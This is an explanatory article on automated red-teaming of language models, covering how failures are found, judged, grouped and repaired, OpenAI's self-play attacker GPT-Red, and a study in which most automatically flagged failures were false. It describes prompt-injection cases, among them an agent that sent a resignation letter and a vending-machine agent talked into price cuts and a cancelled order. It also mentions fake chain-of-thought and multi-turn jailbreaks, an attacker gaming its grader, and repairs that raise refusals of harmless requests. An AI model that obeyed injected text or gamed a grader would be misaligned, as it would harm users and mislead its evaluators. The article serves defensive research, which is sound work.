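# When automated red-teaming finds model failures faster than developers can fix them

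## How model failures are found, sorted and fixed

Automated red-teaming uses a program or an AI model to search for inputs that make another AI model misbehave. Red-teaming, a term computer security borrowed from military exercises, means attacking one's own system to find its weak points before an outsider does. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a weapon, and to ignore instructions from people who aren't authorized to give them. This training works most of the time, and red-teamers look for the cases where it fails.

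People used to red-team models by hand, writing one hostile message at a time. Programs now produce failing conversations far faster than anyone can read them, so much of the work has shifted to checking the reported failures and fixing the real ones.

### Attacker, target and judge

An automated search is a loop with three parts, all of which can be language models. The attacker writes an input, the target (the model under test) answers it, and the judge decides whether the answer breaks the developer's rules. In many versions, the judge's verdict goes back to the attacker, which revises the input and sends it again.

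In an early study, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to write questions for a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind chatbot and a smaller model to flag offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 flagged replies. One case they had in mind was Tay, a 2016 chatbot that Microsoft took down within 16 hours, by their account, after users goaded it into racist posts.

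By 2026 an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, could run a whole red-teaming exercise. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) tested an agent built by their own security firm, Dreadnode. An operator described the goals in plain English, and nobody wrote any code. The agent chose the attack methods, ran them against Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, and scored the results. In about three hours it ran 674 attacks, consisting of 7,727 trials, and logged 573 findings.

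That figure should be discounted somewhat, because the run used only three attack methods, and Dheekonda and colleagues say that a full assessment takes days. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, so the success rate is weak evidence about the strongest current systems. But a few days is still fast for one operator, and the large developers now train their own automated attackers, such as the one in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red*. Help Net Security concludes that the valuable skill becomes triage, or deciding which of several hundred automated findings reflect a real risk in a particular product.

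### Failures, flaws and candidates

A failure is one instance of a model doing something its developer says it should not do. A flaw is a weakness that causes a set of failures and that one repair would remove. A candidate is a suspected failure or flaw that nobody has confirmed.

Failures can far outnumber the flaws that cause them. In one of the 2022 experiments, Perez and colleagues rewarded the attacker whenever it drew an offensive reply. By the end, it succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time, but 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible" and were variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. A thousand such failures may come from a single flaw. The researchers also sorted their 18,444 flagged cases into 100 clusters by similarity of wording. This made the cases easier to read through, but it did not show how many flaws there were, because the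 researchers had chosen the number of clusters themselves and similarly worded questions can cause failures for different reasons.

Unconfirmed candidates are the other source of inflated numbers. Perez and colleagues advised developers to use a judge that raises many false alarms only to find candidates for other classifiers or people to check. The Llama Scout figures show how much this can matter. The target fully complied with 401 of the 674 attacks, partially complied with 20 and refused the other 253, yet there are 573 findings. If no attack counts for more than one finding, at least 152 findings come from attacks that the target refused, and the lowest severity band also contains exactly 152. The reported attack success rate of 85 per cent is 573 divided by 674. Counting only the attacks that got at least partial compliance lowers it to 62 per cent.

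The same language model served as both attacker and judge in that study, and Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges share the biases of the models they evaluate. One response is to use several judges. The pipeline in *AdversaBench* (2026) records a failure immediately if all its judges agree, and sends split votes to another model. This catches errors by individual judges, but not errors they all make.

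### Why a failing prompt is unlike a faulty line of code

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft's red team, describes an ordinary software bug that makes a useful comparison with model failures. A video-processing application relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used media library, and a specially made file could exploit that version to reach internal systems. Because the flaw was in a specific version of the library, the developers could fix it directly by updating the library, which they also moved into an isolated environment.

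A prompt that draws a harmful answer gives a developer much less information. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the red team may not know how likely the prompt is to work again, has little insight into why it worked, and may have to argue about whether the answer was harmful.

A language model normally picks each word by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can fail on one run and pass on the next. If a prompt fails one time in fifty, the chance that ten re-tests in a row will all pass is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, even if nothing has been fixed. A few passing re-tests therefore give a developer little reason to close the report. It takes roughly 150 passes in a row before a failure rate of one in fifty looks implausible.

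The cause of a failure is hard to find because a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, the numbers set during training, and nobody can identify the few responsible. In one partial exception, Perez and colleagues traced an offensive joke to the training text, where it occurred 546 times. Deleting the joke from that text helps only the next model, since the current one has already learned it.

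A repair can also cause problems elsewhere. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that further training on one narrow task may change what a model refuses outside that task. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured such problems for activation steering, a technique that pushes a model's internal signals towards refusal while it runs, without changing its weights. They collected 50 confirmed failures for each of eight open models, 400 in all, and tried four steering methods on four of the models. For each failure, they generated 19 harmful rewordings, which the repaired model should refuse, and 10 harmless requests with similar words or structure, which it should answer.

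On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one method raised the refusal rate for harmful prompts from 31.2 to 81.5 per cent, but the share of similar harmless prompts that the model answered fell from 97.1 to 70.8 per cent. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.07 points, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the side effect. Such a large loss of harmless answers is not inevitable, since a small Qwen model trained with another method refused 92.5 per cent of harmful prompts while its harmless answers fell only from 98.6 to 94.2 per cent, although its MMLU score fell by almost five points. The harmless prompts were deliberately similar to attacks, so the 26-point loss on the Llama model does not imply an equal loss in everyday use. The loss affects people who ask legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

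### The repairs available

Developers have five main kinds of repair, and they differ widely in speed.

- Further training teaches the model itself to behave differently. It needs heavy computing and long validation cycles, as Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, stress, and its familiar side effect is the refusal of harmless requests, which *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) sets against a block rate above 95 per cent for unsafe ones.
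- A safety classifier is a smaller model that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a new one took 30 to 40 minutes to create, one to two hours to evaluate and sometimes days to deploy, and wrongful blocks on one set of biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent.
- A product change alters the software around the model, for instance by making an agent ask before it sends an email. It can ship as fast as any other software update, and the price is an extra step for the user, who may click through it unread.
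- Restricted access keeps a capability for vetted customers. Switching it off for everyone else is quick, but vetting is manual work, and legitimate users who are not on the list go without.
- Withdrawal takes the model out of service. It can happen within hours and every user pays for it, in one recent case for 19 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

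The half-hour for a classifier is the most optimistic figure in that list. Anthropic also says the whole response often takes one to ten days when adjusting the classifiers is enough, and weeks to months when an attack exposes a fundamental weakness that needs a new kind of defence. A classifier can block attempts to exploit a flaw, but it leaves the underlying model unchanged, so an attacker who gets round the filter can still exploit the flaw.

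Developers can partly choose how much a classifier over-blocks. For its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to trigger on requests it knew were probably harmless, with a wider margin than at any earlier launch. It expected this to frustrate users, but fewer dangerous requests should slip past. Anthropic runs these classifiers alongside access controls, safety training and monitoring, so developers are usually choosing a combination of safeguards.

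Arif and colleagues developed a "policy patch" as a middle option between retraining and filtering. The patch is a short string of learned numbers that the software places in front of every input, and for one Llama model it adds 0.003 per cent to the parameter count. A vendor could send it to customers much as a software company sends a security update. But the patch is trained to imitate a safer model, so it can only fix flaws that some available model already handles well.

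### From finding to release

The stages, in order, are search, confirmation, grouping, ranking, repair, re-testing and a decision about release. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case that covers most of them. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. The agent is exposed to prompt injection, in which an instruction hidden in material it reads, such as an email, diverts it from the user's task. OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of these attacks. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent a letter of resignation instead. The company retrained the agent, giving priority to attacks that still succeeded, and released the new version to all Atlas users along with stronger surrounding safeguards. It also uses the records of successful attacks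 to improve its monitoring and the agent's standing instructions. Someone or something must have grouped the attacks before the repair, because it targeted a class of attacks rather than a single email.

Human attention is scarce well before the repair stage. Canesse and colleagues started with 122,512 answers to assemble their 400 failures. An automated classifier cut those answers to 6,380 candidates, a language model ranked the candidates by harmfulness, and people read the top 200 for each of the eight models. People therefore read at most about a quarter of the candidates. This is reasonable for researchers who want clear examples, but a developer who works the same way depends on the automated ranking to put the dangerous cases near the top.

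Microsoft has published the fullest account of this work inside a large company. Its AI red team, formed in 2018, had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The team starts with a harm it fears and works back to how an attacker could cause it. It uses its own toolkit, PyRIT, to generate attacks and score answers in bulk, partly because repeated runs give an estimate of how often a failure occurs. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that automated scoring works well for simple matters such as hate speech but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where only a specialist can tell whether an answer is accurate enough to be dangerous. Some of the most serious suspected failures therefore take the longest to confirm. Some tests also need people throughout. To check an image generator for gender bias, for example, the team ran each prompt 50 times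 and labelled the pictures by hand.

The severity of a failure depends on what the model is used for. A model that summarises patient records can do more harm than the same model helping someone write fiction. Bullwinkel and colleagues also think a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker works hard to extract it. Both judgements require knowledge of the product and its users, which an attack log does not describe.

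Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to deal with them, so the company can speed up discovery without adding engineers to do repairs. For its Phi-3 models, the company ran "break-fix cycles", repeated rounds of attack and repair. Because repairs may introduce new risks, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that continuous attack and defence may work better than a single round. They aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth, and they do not expect the work to end. Microsoft's published tallies count operations and products, so they do not show whether the product teams kept up.

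### The arithmetic of a backlog

A backlog is the stock of confirmed flaws that have not yet been fixed. It grows by arrivals minus repairs:

open flaws after *t* days = open flaws at the start + (new flaws per day − repaired flaws per day) × *t*

In an invented example, an automated attacker produces 500 conversations a day that its judge scores as failures. Reviewers confirm 250 of them. On average, 50 confirmed failures share one flaw, so the confirmed failures come from 5 new flaws a day. If developers fix 2 flaws a day, the backlog grows by 3 a day, or 90 in 30 days.

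The remedies act on different stages, and only some of them change the 90.

| Stage | Remedy | Effect in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | More accurate judges, more expert reviewers | Up to 250 fewer conversations to read each day; still 5 new flaws |
| Grouping | Deduplication | 5 items enter the queue each day instead of 250 |
| Ranking | A severity scale | Still 90 more open flaws, but the worst get fixed first |
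| Repair | Further training, classifiers, product changes | Fixes rise above 2 a day; at 5 the backlog stops growing |
| Release decision | Restricted access, withdrawal | Still 90 more open flaws, with fewer people exposed to them |

A perfect judge would halve the amount reviewers have to read but would not change the backlog. To keep the backlog from growing, the team has to fix more flaws per day or find fixes that each resolve several flaws.

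The sum treats each day's five flaws as new, but a real attacker will keep finding flaws that are already in the queue, as the one that kept returning to invisibility did. New flaws should therefore arrive more slowly over time, unless the attacker changes its methods or the model changes. The sum also ignores the flaws that repairs can introduce. If one repair in four introduced a new flaw, the team's 2 fixes a day would add half a flaw to the daily arrivals, and the backlog would be 105 instead of 90. The count also depends on how much the developer searches. If the developer switched off the attacker for a month, the backlog would fall by 60, but the undiscovered flaws would all still be in the model.

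## GPT-Red: OpenAI's automated attacker

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model it had trained to attack its other models. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a new family of models. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which OpenAI divides into two kinds. Indirect injections reach an agent through an email, web page or file. In a direct injection, a user types text into the chat to override the instructions of the company running the product.

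Earlier automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work, a weakness OpenAI had already described. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022, for example, kept returning to the subject of invisibility. OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by training GPT-Red and its targets together. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of recent GPT-5 models, and OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run.

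### Self-play

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In self-play, the task is a contest against another model that is also learning. OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and had it compete against a varied group of defenders.

Each round starts with an ordinary task from OpenAI's normal training, such as a question that requires a web search. The training program picks a defender, a place where hostile text could plausibly get in, and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender leak simulated private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. It then submits a final version, and the program discards the practice runs. If the attack passes a validity check, the program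 inserts it and the defender continues its task. Training then updates both models according to their rewards.

GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack is valid and achieves the goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the malicious instruction and finishing the user's original task. If it didn't have to finish, the defender could score well by abandoning every task at the first suspicious sentence.

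OpenAI found that GPT-Red's success rate against a defender fell whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, and recovered when GPT-Red found another. Crude attacks appeared early in training and elaborate ones later. In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders improved faster and ended up more robust when the attacker was also learning than when it was fixed.

With a single defender, the attacker usually settled on a narrow set of tricks. In a run against nine defenders, it found attacks that worked on one model but not always on the other eight, so it had apparently learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

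### What counts as a valid failure

GPT-Red is rewarded for making the defender fail, which it could exploit by cheating. If it could rewrite the user's own request, for example, it could make the defender do almost anything, and the failure would be meaningless. Each training environment therefore has a threat model that defines what GPT-Red controls and what it has to achieve. It can typically change one tool response, such as a single search result, or a few unimportant files, but it cannot change the user's standing instructions. Ordinary programs and language models check each attack, and invalid attacks receive no reward.

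Jailbreaks need a different score because harmful answers vary in how much they help the attacker. OpenAI scores each jailbreak by comparing the defender's answer with a description of a maximally harmful one. It rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation or some other superficial change, since the answer would give the attacker nothing new.

These checks confirm failures automatically, and they work best when a program can verify the outcome, such as whether the defender deleted a directory. They still let some false reports through. In one of OpenAI's examples, the defender's instructions banned certain symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program recorded as a failure. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. An attacker that learns from a judge's verdicts will find the judge's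 weaknesses as well as the target's. OpenAI later revised the grading in its published tests to make it harder to exploit.

The threat model sometimes lets GPT-Red see everything the defender did after reading an attack, which few outsiders could do. But it restricts GPT-Red to one insertion point, while a real attacker might plant text in several places.

### GPT-Red against human red-teamers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people in a replica of a public contest run in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original contest, in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios over three weeks. In each scenario, an agent had an ordinary job, and the attacker could insert text in a designated place to try to trigger a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give the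 user no sign that anything had gone wrong. Participants could try an attack repeatedly before submitting it for judging.

For its replica, OpenAI removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1, a model from 2025. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for people.

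OpenAI's announcement presents the human figure of 13 per cent as a share of scenarios, but its paper compares average attack success rates. The two can differ widely, because hundreds of people trying different ideas will break many scenarios that a typical attack does not. Dziemian and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, with no more than nine for any pairing of a model and a scenario. People must therefore have broken at least 298 of the 533 possible pairings, or 56 per cent. Unless GPT-5.1 was much harder to break than most of the other models, 13 per cent is probably the success rate of an average human attack, and people collectively broke a larger share of the scenarios.

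Some of GPT-Red's lead also comes from being able to test drafts on the defender. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human average when it had to write an attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test drafts. GPT-Red did better still, so its training also helped. OpenAI cautions that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. A contest with fixed scenarios gives them little chance to do so.

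OpenAI ran two further tests on agents closer to real products. One used ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent. GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red also succeeded on harder ones. The other test targeted a live agent, built by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, offer a new item worth over $100 for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

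### From attack to training data

OpenAI trains its next production model on GPT-Red's attacks alongside the model's usual tasks, and the model learns to resist them in the same way as the defenders did. This skips most of the usual confirming, grouping and ranking of attacks, and nobody has to name the flaw, rate its severity or assign an engineer to fix it. Duplicates are useful too, because each variation on a weakness gives the model another example to practice on.

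OpenAI sorted one set of attacks by how often each succeeded over repeated trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing.

A disadvantage is that the developer gets a poorer record of what it has fixed. A developer can look up a closed ticket a year later and re-test the flaw it describes, but a training run lowers failure rates across thousands of examples without identifying the weaknesses behind them. OpenAI can partly make up for this by keeping old attacks and running them against each new model.

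The method is also slow to help people who use the current model. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found injections that copied themselves from agent to agent in simulations, somewhat like a computer worm. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and planned to train future models against these injections. Until those models arrive, current ones need other protections. Outside commentators suggested limiting which agents can write to files or send messages, and a developer can sometimes retrain a safety classifier from a few examples.

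Some findings still need individual attention. OpenAI disclosed the vending-machine flaws separately, and new safeguards for that agent were being tested in July. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, that it reproduces, mitigates and re-tests jailbreaks as people report them. Training on generated attacks therefore removes a large part of the queue, but developers still have to fix the flaws that outsiders report and those in the software around the model.

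### Two success rates that measure different things

An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct injection that OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought". The attacker's text imitates the private reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and the model may mistake that text for its own reasoning. OpenAI reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's flagship model. On the benchmark in OpenAI's paper, the success rate similarly fell from 94.8 to 4.1 per cent.

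OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. This is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including many weak ones, so it can be low even if a dangerous class of attack succeeds much more often. If fake chain-of-thought attacks also succeeded 4.1 per cent of the time in this test, they could make up at most 1.2 per cent of the attempts, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.05 per cent. The fake chain-of-thought figures, by contrast, follow one class of attack, chosen because it had worked, from an old model to a new one. They are good evidence that OpenAI largely fixed that weakness.

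The average is also calculated per query. OpenAI divides the number of successful attacks by the number of times the attacker queried the defender, so an attacker that fails 99 times and then succeeds has a success rate of 1 per cent. If GPT-Red made 100 independent attempts at a scenario, each with a 0.05 per cent chance of success, it would succeed at least once about 5 per cent of the time. The 84 per cent against GPT-5.1 and the 0.05 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol therefore don't form a single trend, since the first is a share of scenarios, by OpenAI's account, and involved indirect injections.

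An automated attacker can make a million attempts, which at a rate of 0.05 per cent would produce 500 failures. Those failures could come from hundreds of flaws or from three. Indirect injections succeed more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol as 3.77 per cent, which would mean 37,700 failures in a million attempts. GPT-Red succeeded slightly less often against the two cheaper models in the family, at 3.32 and 2.94 per cent. These rates don't predict how often users will suffer a successful attack, because that also depends on how often they are attacked and on the safeguards around the model.

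GPT-5.6 did worst on OpenAI's own hardest tests. To test the model against difficult attacks and in unfamiliar surroundings, OpenAI held back the strongest half of one set of attacks, several whole datasets, and every task in which an agent writes software. These attacks still succeeded between 11 and almost 50 per cent of the time. Developers can learn more about what remains to be fixed from these results than from the 0.05 per cent figure.

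### How robustness carries over to other attackers

GPT-Red supplied both the training examples for GPT-5.6 and many of the attacks used to test it. So a low attack success rate may mean that GPT-5.6 resists prompt injection in general, or only that it has learned to resist the kinds of attacks GPT-Red tends to produce. Attacks from other sources help distinguish these possibilities.

In the first such test, OpenAI replayed human attacks from the 2025 contest on GPT-5.6. None succeeded, once a person had checked and corrected one misgraded case. But those attacks were several months old and targeted earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied a more capable model in September, includes a newer test. Gray Swan, the company that ran the 2025 contest, selected 1,810 attacks from its contests in the first part of 2026 and estimated how often at least one of 15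 attempts at a scenario would succeed.

| Source of attacks | What the rate counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct | Successful attempts | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| GPT-Red, indirect | Successful attempts | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan contests, indirect | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The 27 per cent is higher than the other figures for GPT-5.6 Sol mostly because it allows 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, 27 per cent would correspond to a success rate of about 2.1 per cent per attempt. That is somewhat below GPT-Red's 3.77 per cent, so GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to GPT-Red seems to have carried over reasonably well to attacks from other sources.

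The results for GPT-6 Astra are less reassuring. The 8.5 per cent success rate for Gray Swan's attacks corresponds to about 0.6 per cent per attempt, nearly three times GPT-Red's rate of 0.21 per cent. GPT-Red's success rate fell 18-fold from the previous model, while the estimated rate for Gray Swan's attacks fell only about 3.5-fold. The conversion is rough, since attempts at the same scenario are rarely independent and the two tests use different tasks. Still, a gap this large is what one would expect if OpenAI's training had started to work better against its own attacker than against others. Both rates fell, so the newer model is harder to attack. The gain against GPT-Red was also smaller for GPT-6 Sol, against which 2.87 per cent of indirect attacks succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

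Training a model to resist one kind of attack may do little against another. Despite its training on prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's test of jailbreaks spread over several messages, probably partly because GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and long conversations. The form of the attack can also greatly affect the result. VentureBeat cites a test of the earlier GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, a firm that makes testing tools, in which jailbreak success rose from 4.3 per cent at baseline to 78.5 per cent over several messages.

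Several studies from 2025 and 2026 give reason to distrust a very low attack success rate from a single source. An adaptive attacker studies a particular defence and adjusts to it, unlike a fixed list of old attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a 2025 contest in which more than 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks succeeded against agents built on 22 models. The organisers selected attacks from the contest for a benchmark, which had a success rate close to 100 per cent across all the agents they tested. The benchmark favours attacks that had already worked, so its success rate indicates the worst case and is a poor estimate of how often an average attack succeeds.

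Dziemian and colleagues also found no sign that people were running out of attacks. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, but should have slowed if few flaws were left to find. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates from the 8,648 successes, and participants could reuse attacks from one model on another. The steady pace may therefore reflect many variations on a few flaws. Estimating how many flaws remain unseen requires a different kind of data.

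### The comparison with Google's Gemini

Google has a similar problem with Gemini, whose agents also read material written by strangers. In its paper, OpenAI cites work by Shi and colleagues (2025) on defending Gemini against indirect injection. It groups this work with earlier research that either prompted an existing model to attack or trained an attacker on narrow goals in a few environments. By that account, GPT-Red's advantage is mostly its scale and variety, though OpenAI is describing a competitor's work.

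The public contest offers a more direct comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model for much of 2025, had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models, at 8.5 per cent of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5 per cent. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its robustness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both very capable and easy to divert. Participants chose which models to attack without seeing the models' names, so popularity probably doesn't explain the difference. But the figures are for 2025 models, and they don't measure how much automated red-teaming contributed to either result.

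### Capability and refusals

A model can resist attacks by refusing more requests or doing less, and OpenAI designed the defender's reward to discourage both. OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6's general capabilities and its tendency to refuse legitimate requests, and found that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected". The announcement gives no figures to support this.

Other published scores are consistent with the claim. On HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models help doctors, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 51.8. But the two models differ in many ways, and general improvement could hide a loss caused by the robustness training. A better test would be to train the same model with and without GPT-Red's attacks, then give both versions harmless tasks that resemble injections. For example, a user might ask an agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's email, and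 a model that had learned to distrust every instruction in an email would fail at the task.

OpenAI's claim also covers only the model, not the separate safeguards against misuse in hacking that come with GPT-5.6. These safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI accepts that they hinder some legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 while refusing fewer harmless ones.

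## A study in which 19 of 312 reported failures were real

OpenAI relied largely on programs and language models to decide which of GPT-Red's attacks had worked. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) checked such automated verdicts by hand. Their automated judges reported 312 failures by two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and human reviewers confirmed 19 of them.

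### From published claims to test prompts

The researchers first searched the two models' system cards for claims about self-harm, violence and bias. They found 56, but outsiders can test only 29 of them by prompting the models. Most of the others concern the models' inner workings or evaluations that outsiders cannot repeat.

A model can answer a harmful request without contradicting the claim being tested. One system card, for example, says that models occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, so compliance would support that claim. The researchers decided that answering a harmful request would count against 11 of the 29 claims, and they had suitable prompts for nine of those.

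The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of requests that a model should refuse. The researchers chose 97 and used a program to vary the wording by swapping in synonyms, adding or removing adjectives and adverbs, switching between first and third person, paraphrasing whole requests, or replacing one identity group with another. Checks then removed variants that were ungrammatical, too different in meaning from the original or nearly identical to it, which left 1,836.

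Both models refused more than 95 per cent of the original prompts. Three automated judges then labelled each answer to a variant as refusal or compliance, by majority vote. They flagged 312 of 3,417 eligible answers (9 per cent) as candidate failures, meaning that the model had refused the original prompt but apparently complied with the variant.

### Why most candidates failed review

Three researchers independently assessed whether each variant still had the harmful intent of the original. If it did, or might have, they also assessed whether the model had really complied.

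| Reviewers' conclusion | Candidates |
|---|---|
| The variant had lost the harmful intent | 159 |
| No agreement on the variant's intent | 18 |
| The model had not really complied | 94 |
| Unclear, or no agreement, whether the model had complied | 22 |
| Real failure | 19 |

In the largest group, the test was at fault because the model answered a question that was no longer the harmful one, so the judges may have been right to call the answer compliance. The 94 cases in the third row are mistakes by the judges. The judges were right about only 19 of the 113 answers on which reviewers reached a definite verdict.

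In a sample of 150 variants, 89 per cent kept the harmful intent, but only 28 per cent of the 312 candidates clearly did. Models tend to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a search for answered prompts disproportionately collects variants that lost the harmful intent. A developer who spot-checks the test prompts before the run will therefore underestimate how many candidates are false.

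The reviewers left 40 candidates undecided. Even if all of those were real failures, 81 per cent of the reports would still be false.

The 19 confirmed failures still matter because they contradict six of the nine claims that the researchers could test. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but listed them when a variant of the request named another group. Moshood and colleagues say this contradicts a statement that the model "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". But that statement described results on a particular test of bias, so Anthropic could reply that it never meant the claim so broadly. The three researchers agreed only moderately on which claims a wrongly answered request would contradict.

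### Deciding what correct behaviour is

Software testers call whatever decides if an output is correct a "test oracle", and the difficulty of finding a reliable one the "oracle problem". *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function returns "false" for 1900. A tester who knew only that leap years are divisible by four would report a bug, but the function is right because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The tester needs a source for the full rule to judge the output correctly.

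No rule that short is enough to decide whether a chatbot's answer about self-harm gives too much detail. With a written specification, reviewers at least have something to consult when they disagree. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies that used language models to test software and found that just over half reached their verdicts without any specification. They argue that the phrase "LLM as a judge" describes how a tester gets a verdict but gives no reason to trust it.

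Some experimental evidence suggests that specifications help, though it comes from ordinary code. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) found that tests based on a specification caught more real bugs and rejected correct code far less often. A competing method caught 28 of 30 bugs but also added requirements that were not in the specification. A judge of chatbots can make the same mistake by flagging behaviour the developer never prohibited.

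A specification also has to cover the failures that occur. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automated judge could score only whether the agent understood the customer, personalised the service and kept to the "brand voice". Over 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts and filed 113 of them under brand voice. The product's pass-or-fail check did not use the judge's scores. In a batch of 100 conversations, people found 23 distinct defects and the check reported none.

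### The cost of checking

If one check takes 10 minutes, checking all 312 candidates would take 52 hours, or 2.7 hours for each of the 19 real failures. In this study three people checked every candidate, which would raise the total to 156 hours, or 8.2 hours for each real failure.

Most of that time goes on false reports. If 94.2 per cent of reports were valid, as in Anthropic's programme for finding software vulnerabilities, each real finding would take less than 11 minutes of checking. The attacker's speed makes the problem worse. Dreadnode's agent logged 573 findings in about three hours, which would take one person about 95 hours to check.

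### How an accurate judge produces mostly false reports

Some studies report much better judges. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 randomly chosen answers to jailbreak attempts. The experts agreed with each other on 93.4 per cent of the answers, and three automated judges agreed with one or other expert on 88.5 to 97.1 per cent.

A judge that usually agrees with people can still produce mostly false reports if real failures are rare. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, people checked 500 responses and agreed with the judge on 90.8 per cent. The judge missed 3 of 186 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 13.7 per cent. The right-hand column below applies the same error rates to 10,000 responses of which 1 per cent are harmful.

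| | People's sample | If 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmful responses | 186 | 100 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 183 | 98 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 43 | 1,356 |
| Share of flags that are real | 81% | 7% |

The judge is equally good in both columns. To make half of the flags in the second column real, a developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 13.7 per cent to about 1 per cent, the same as the failure rate. Developers who make a model safer therefore need a better judge to keep the same share of reports real. In the study by Moshood and colleagues, confirmed failures made up 0.6 per cent of eligible answers.

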